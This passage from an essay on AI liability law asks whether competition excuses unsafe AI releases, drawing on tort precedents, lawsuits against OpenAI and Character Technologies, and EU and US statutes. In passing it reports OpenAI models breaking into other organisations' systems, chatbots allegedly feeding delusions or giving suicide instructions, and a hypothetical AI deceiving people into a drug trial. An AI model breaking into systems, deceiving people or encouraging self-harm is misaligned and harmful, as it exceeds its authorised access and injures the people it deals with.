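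The suspicion also proves less than critics think. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the legal shops would be shut. The bootleggers' motives are a reason to read the law carefully, but we can't judge from them whether it is a good one.

Companies can capture a government by keeping it from making rules as well as by writing them. A $100 million fund that tries to end the career of a legislator who sponsored a safety law is at least as worrying in this respect as a company's endorsement of the law. No company should have the final say on the rules, whether it wants them or not. Young noted that monitoring schemes sponsored by employers often fail when they leave out the workers. Lawmakers could apply this lesson by listening to patients' groups,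 victims of fake images and independent scientists as much as to companies.

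## Do courts and legislators accept competition as a defence?

Someone injured by a product can usually sue its maker in two ways. In a negligence claim, she argues that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. In a product liability claim, she argues that the product was defective. In the European Union and most American states, product liability is largely strict, so a company may have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product however careful it was.

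Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten heart tablets a day instead of one. In a negligence case, the court would look at the company's conduct, such as how long it tested the chatbot and what it did about the faults it found. In a product liability case, the court would ask whether the chatbot was as safe as it should have been.

Neither kind of claim has a recognised defence that competitors would have done the same. But competitors' conduct can still be evidence. If every AI company tests its chatbots for a week, a company that did so will argue to the jury that a week must be reasonable.

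### Can a whole industry be careless?

The Second Circuit answered that argument in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T. J. Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after the first of them received one. The masters of the two tugs had their own radios, but neither worked. Judge Learned Hand described these personal sets as "partly a toy". The tugs' owner could point out that only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

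Hand replied that reasonable care is usually what most people in a business do, but that a whole business may lag behind. He wrote that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held both the tugs' owner and the owner of the leaky barges liable.

Hand's line was broader than the case required. He found that the tug business had no custom on radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't, so he only had to side with the careful owners. A radio was also cheap and fairly reliable. An AI company would say that three months of extra testing costs much more.

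In a later barge case, United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Under this formula, a court that counted lost market share as a burden would in effect accept competition as a defence. The rich firm from the earlier example would lose $400 million by waiting three months to fix a chatbot that will otherwise seriously injure 200 people. If each injury costs $1 million, the harm comes to $200 million, and the firm can argue that waiting is too great a burden. But most of the $400 million would go to a rival, so it is hardly a loss to society. If patients would lose only $50 million by doing without the chatbot for three months, waiting is well worth it.

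Courts still treat custom much as Hand did. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, following custom is evidence of care but doesn't rule out negligence (quoted in H2O's law school text *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Medicine is the main exception, because the profession's own customs set the standard for doctors.

Industry custom can also raise the standard that courts apply. If nine AI companies out of ten test how their chatbots respond to talk of suicide, the tenth will struggle to explain why it didn't. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the American government's AI Risk Management Framework, carry some legal force, because courts ask what practice is reasonable. One tug company's use of radios helped persuade Hand that the others were "too slack". A careful company that acts alone may therefore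 change what courts expect of its rivals, which is another reason to think its restraint can achieve something.

In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018), the Supreme Court of California considered industry custom in a product liability case. William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road, and the crash paralysed him. He argued that stability control, which brakes individual wheels to correct a skid, should have been standard on the truck. His expert put the cost at $300 to $350 a truck. No manufacturer made it standard on pickups in 2005, and Toyota was the first to offer it as an option.

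The court held that a manufacturer can't use its rivals' conduct simply to show that it was "acting no worse than its competitors". But a jury may consider the rivals' designs if they reflect independent research into the right balance of safety, cost and usefulness. Suppose five AI companies all decided that their chatbots should give information on medicine doses. Their agreement would be useful evidence if each company had studied the question itself, but it would not be evidence of safety if four had skipped the study because the first had.

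Jurors may not distinguish between these uses. Toyota's lawyer told them that if Kim was right, "we sure have a lot of ticking time bombs out there". The jury found for Toyota, and the court let the verdict stand. Competition was not a legal defence, but the fact that no other manufacturer had fitted the device may well have helped Toyota.

### What have courts decided about chatbots?

Product liability covers only products, and courts have been reluctant to treat wrong information as a product. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a newspaper reader who had kept horseradish on her skin for hours because a printed tip mistakenly said hours instead of minutes.

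Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Her ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

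The table gives the main claims and where each case has got to.

| Who sued | Main allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia, 2024 | Character's app was dangerous by design and led to her son's death | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| Parents of Adam Raine, August 2025 | ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son instructions for suicide, and OpenAI had cut its safety tests short to beat a rival | OpenAI denies causing the death; unproven |
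| Estates of Suzanne Adams and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, late 2025 | ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions until he killed his mother and himself | Two suits in progress; unproven |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI deceived the public and released a dangerous product | Unproven |
| Eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI misled people about safety and created a public nuisance | Unproven; eight separate state courts |

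Judging by Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not use competition as a defence in its answer to the Raine family. The company said that ChatGPT hadn't caused Adam's death, that he had misused it, and that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also said that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A company has good reason to avoid the competition defence, since by saying "we had to keep up" it would admit that it chose to take the risk.

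One victim in the Soelberg case, Adams, was not the ChatGPT user. Her estate sued in a California state court, and her son's estate sued in a federal court. In April 2026 a judge let the federal suit proceed alongside the state one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encourages violence against others and whether it encourages self-harm are different questions. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who is right.

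*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Iowa adds a count about the company's testing of autonomous agents, after the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. Consumer protection law fits these claims because a state can challenge a misleading statement without first proving that a chatbot is a product.

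OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it has introduced age-specific protections, and that it will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026). The company also offered to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. The offer is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were false.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that the states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A lawsuit is poorly suited to this because the order would bind only OpenAI and leave Google, Anthropic and xAI free to continue. OpenAI would then have a much better argument about competition than it has now, but it should make that argument to lawmakers and ask them to bind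 every company.

### Can haste count against a company?

*Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the alleged rush. The state alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to the day before Google's release. It says OpenAI then tested the model for one week instead of months, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who complained that the company had planned the celebration before "knowing if it was safe to launch".

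If Florida or the Raine family can prove this, the rush could count against OpenAI. In a negligence case, it would suggest that the company skipped an available precaution to get ahead of Google. In a deception case, it would undermine OpenAI's public statements about careful testing. Florida can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and a violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

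Haste can also increase damages. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), a California appeals court considered a Ford Pinto that had burst into flames after another car hit it from behind. The court described the Pinto as a rush project in which styling came before engineering. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the fixes were cheap. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Competition from small imported cars helps to explain Ford's hurry but did not excuse it.

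Much of Florida's account comes from press reports and former employees, so a court will want documents and witnesses. Causation may be a harder problem. Adam Raine died in April 2025, about eleven months after GPT-4o's launch. His parents would have to persuade a jury that longer testing in 2024 would have found the fault that harmed him and led OpenAI to fix it. What the company learned from users in those eleven months, and how it responded, may matter more than the launch week.

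If companies write down before a release which rival they fear and why, as an earlier section suggested, a lawyer for an injured family could use that document against them. A company that fears this will keep fewer records, which is a good argument for laws that require it to keep them.

### What is Europe changing?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has chosen to use product liability to discipline AI companies, as David Sacks recommends. But the EU also regulates the most powerful models directly under its AI Act.

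The directive settles that software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's own computers. It leaves out free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. They can't use it to recover purely financial losses, so the victims of a chatbot's bad tax advice would need another kind of claim. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's wrong dose is more like faulty software or the horseradish tip.

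Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This lower burden could decide a family's case over an AI model that even its makers don't fully understand, although the company can still try to rebut the presumption.

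The directive also lists the defences. Among other things, a company can escape liability by proving one of the following:

- It never placed the product on the market.
- The defect probably didn't exist when it did so, unless the defect came from software or updates under its control.
- The defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

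Pressure from competitors isn't on the list of defences. The last one comes closest, because an AI company might argue that nobody yet knows how to find certain faults. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what rivals checked, so testing for only a week is a poor excuse if a month of testing would have found the fault. Countries can also choose to drop this defence in some circumstances. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. That rule would weaken some of the arguments OpenAI has made in the Raine case.

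The European Commission abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025. It would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some that product liability doesn't cover.

### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before releasing it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

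New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but changes the governor negotiated removed the ban.

These laws neither accept nor reject competition as an excuse. A company in California may weaken its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This at least creates a dated record of the company's justification. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety plans, without setting how strict those plans must be, gives them a reason to promise less.

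Under California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it wasn't careless or that something else caused the injury.

### How could the law reach harms that no company can pay for?

Ordinary damages deter a company poorly when the harm would bankrupt it, which is the judgment-proof problem described in the section on incentives. Reformers have suggested several ways to make the company face the cost earlier.

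Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed punitive damages for near misses in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting volunteers for a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. Their injuries might be modest, but the deception shows that the company couldn't control its system, and the same failure could have done far more harm. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk now, because it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe later.

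Suppose the $10 billion firm that refused a $1 billion safeguard against a $1,000 billion disaster also has a 40% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind with its model, which the safeguard would cut to 20%. If a court would impose $6 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the safeguard would save the firm $1.2 billion on average, so the firm would buy it. To charge the firm for the whole $990 billion that it could never pay, the court would need to impose nearly $25 billion. The firm doesn't have that much, but $6 billion is enough to change its decision.

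American law is an obstacle to Weil's rule. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the accident did $10 million of damage, a $6 billion award would be 600 times that amount. Courts also normally require malice or something close to it, while Weil's rule would apply to companies that were merely running a large risk. Nobody would have a reason to sue over an escape that caused no harm. Lawmakers could instead set fixed penalties for dangerous incidents, but companies would then have more reason to hide those incidents.

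Compulsory insurance would make AI companies pay for risk in advance, but no insurer offers enough cover for a catastrophe. The American nuclear industry deals with this problem partly by pooling risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, bringing total cover to about $16 billion.

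If five AI companies each agreed to pay $10 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, victims would have $50 billion instead of whatever one company could pay. The careless company wouldn't lose any more than before, so the pool alone would not make it careful. But the other four would have the expertise to inspect it and a strong reason to do so, because together they could lose $40 billion through its carelessness. Such inspections worked better for nuclear power than they might for AI, because most electricity companies had their own territories and lost no customers by helping one another, whereas AI companies would be opening their laboratories to rivals.

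Kierans and colleagues note that under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI company with inadequate security couldn't put all the blame on the thieves if its stolen model helped terrorists.

Requiring approval before release, as for new medicines, doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay damages. It binds every domestic company, so none loses customers to a domestic rival by waiting for the tests. But a general-purpose model has far more uses than a medicine, and officials may know less about it than its makers do, so they could approve dangerous models or hold up useful ones.

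Sacks objects that AI companies want government approval of their models to replace product liability. Federal approval has had this effect for medical devices, where the Supreme Court held in 2008 that it blocked most injury suits under state law. A year later the Court allowed a suit over the warnings on an approved drug, largely because the statutes were worded differently. Congress could therefore require approval for AI models and state plainly that injured people can still sue.

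| Proposal | Does it work if the company can't pay for a catastrophe? | Does it bind rivals? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Partly, by charging earlier | Only those that have an accident | Needs a smaller accident first, and a change in the law |
| Insurance pool | More money for victims; more care only if members inspect one another | Yes | Rivals would have to open up to rivals |
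| Approval before release | Yes | Yes, within one country | Officials may judge badly or slowly |

### Who wants less liability?

Some legislators want to limit AI developers' liability instead. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or fraud.

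The bill would give the developer of an AI notetaker less reason to fix its errors. The idea behind it is sensible, because a doctor can check the notes and the developer can't examine the patient. But if the notetaker invents a detail in one note in a thousand, the developer is much better placed to fix the problem than ten thousand tired doctors are to catch it.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it.

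Such a shield would matter most for the richest companies. It would remove an expected loss of only $100 million for the $10 billion firm in the earlier example, but $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, which would then lose nearly all its financial reason to buy the safeguard. Publishing a report has some value, but less than that incentive.

Other legislators want to strengthen liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also stop companies from using their terms of service to avoid liability.

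### Is liability enough?

People with very different politics support liability. Josh Marshall can't stand Sacks, but in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* he agrees with him that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have long avoided paying for the harm they do to others. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October belong to both main parties.

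The case for liability is a good one for everyday harms. Nobody has to decide in advance which of a model's thousands of uses are dangerous, since the company knows most about its product and pays if it misjudges the risk. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents that no voluntary report would include. Most importantly, the same rules apply to rivals, so a company that points out that its competitor also skipped the tests shows only that the competitor may owe damages too.

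But Choi and colleagues found that even correct damages don't end a race to launch first. Liability also works badly when nobody can trace the harm to one company. If a woman finds a fake intimate picture of herself and can't tell which of four image generators made it, each company can truthfully say that one of the others probably did, unless it has more than half the market.

California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours after her mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriages. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. If the same rule applied to the four image generators,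 with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and the woman's damages were $100,000, the smallest company would pay $10,000 even though a competitor might have caused the harm.

Courts have seldom used this rule for other products, partly because it suits identical ones. The pills all carried much the same risk, but image generators vary in risk. A company that blocks nearly every fake picture would pay for the failures of a company that blocks none, and would gain little by improving its filter. It would be fairer to divide the damages according to how many such pictures each product lets through, but that would require testing that nobody currently has to do.

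For some harms, no individual could sue successfully. Florida alleges that ChatGPT weakens users' critical thinking, but even if it does, no student could prove that she would have written a better essay three years later without it. A state can sue on behalf of the public, as Florida has, but it must still persuade a court that the effect is real and that OpenAI caused it.

Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. When the eight states sued in October 2026, the families' claims about GPT-4o were still unproven, and OpenAI had long since moved on to newer models. A manager choosing a launch date knows that a rival could take customers next week, while a verdict may take years, and by then the manager may work somewhere else.
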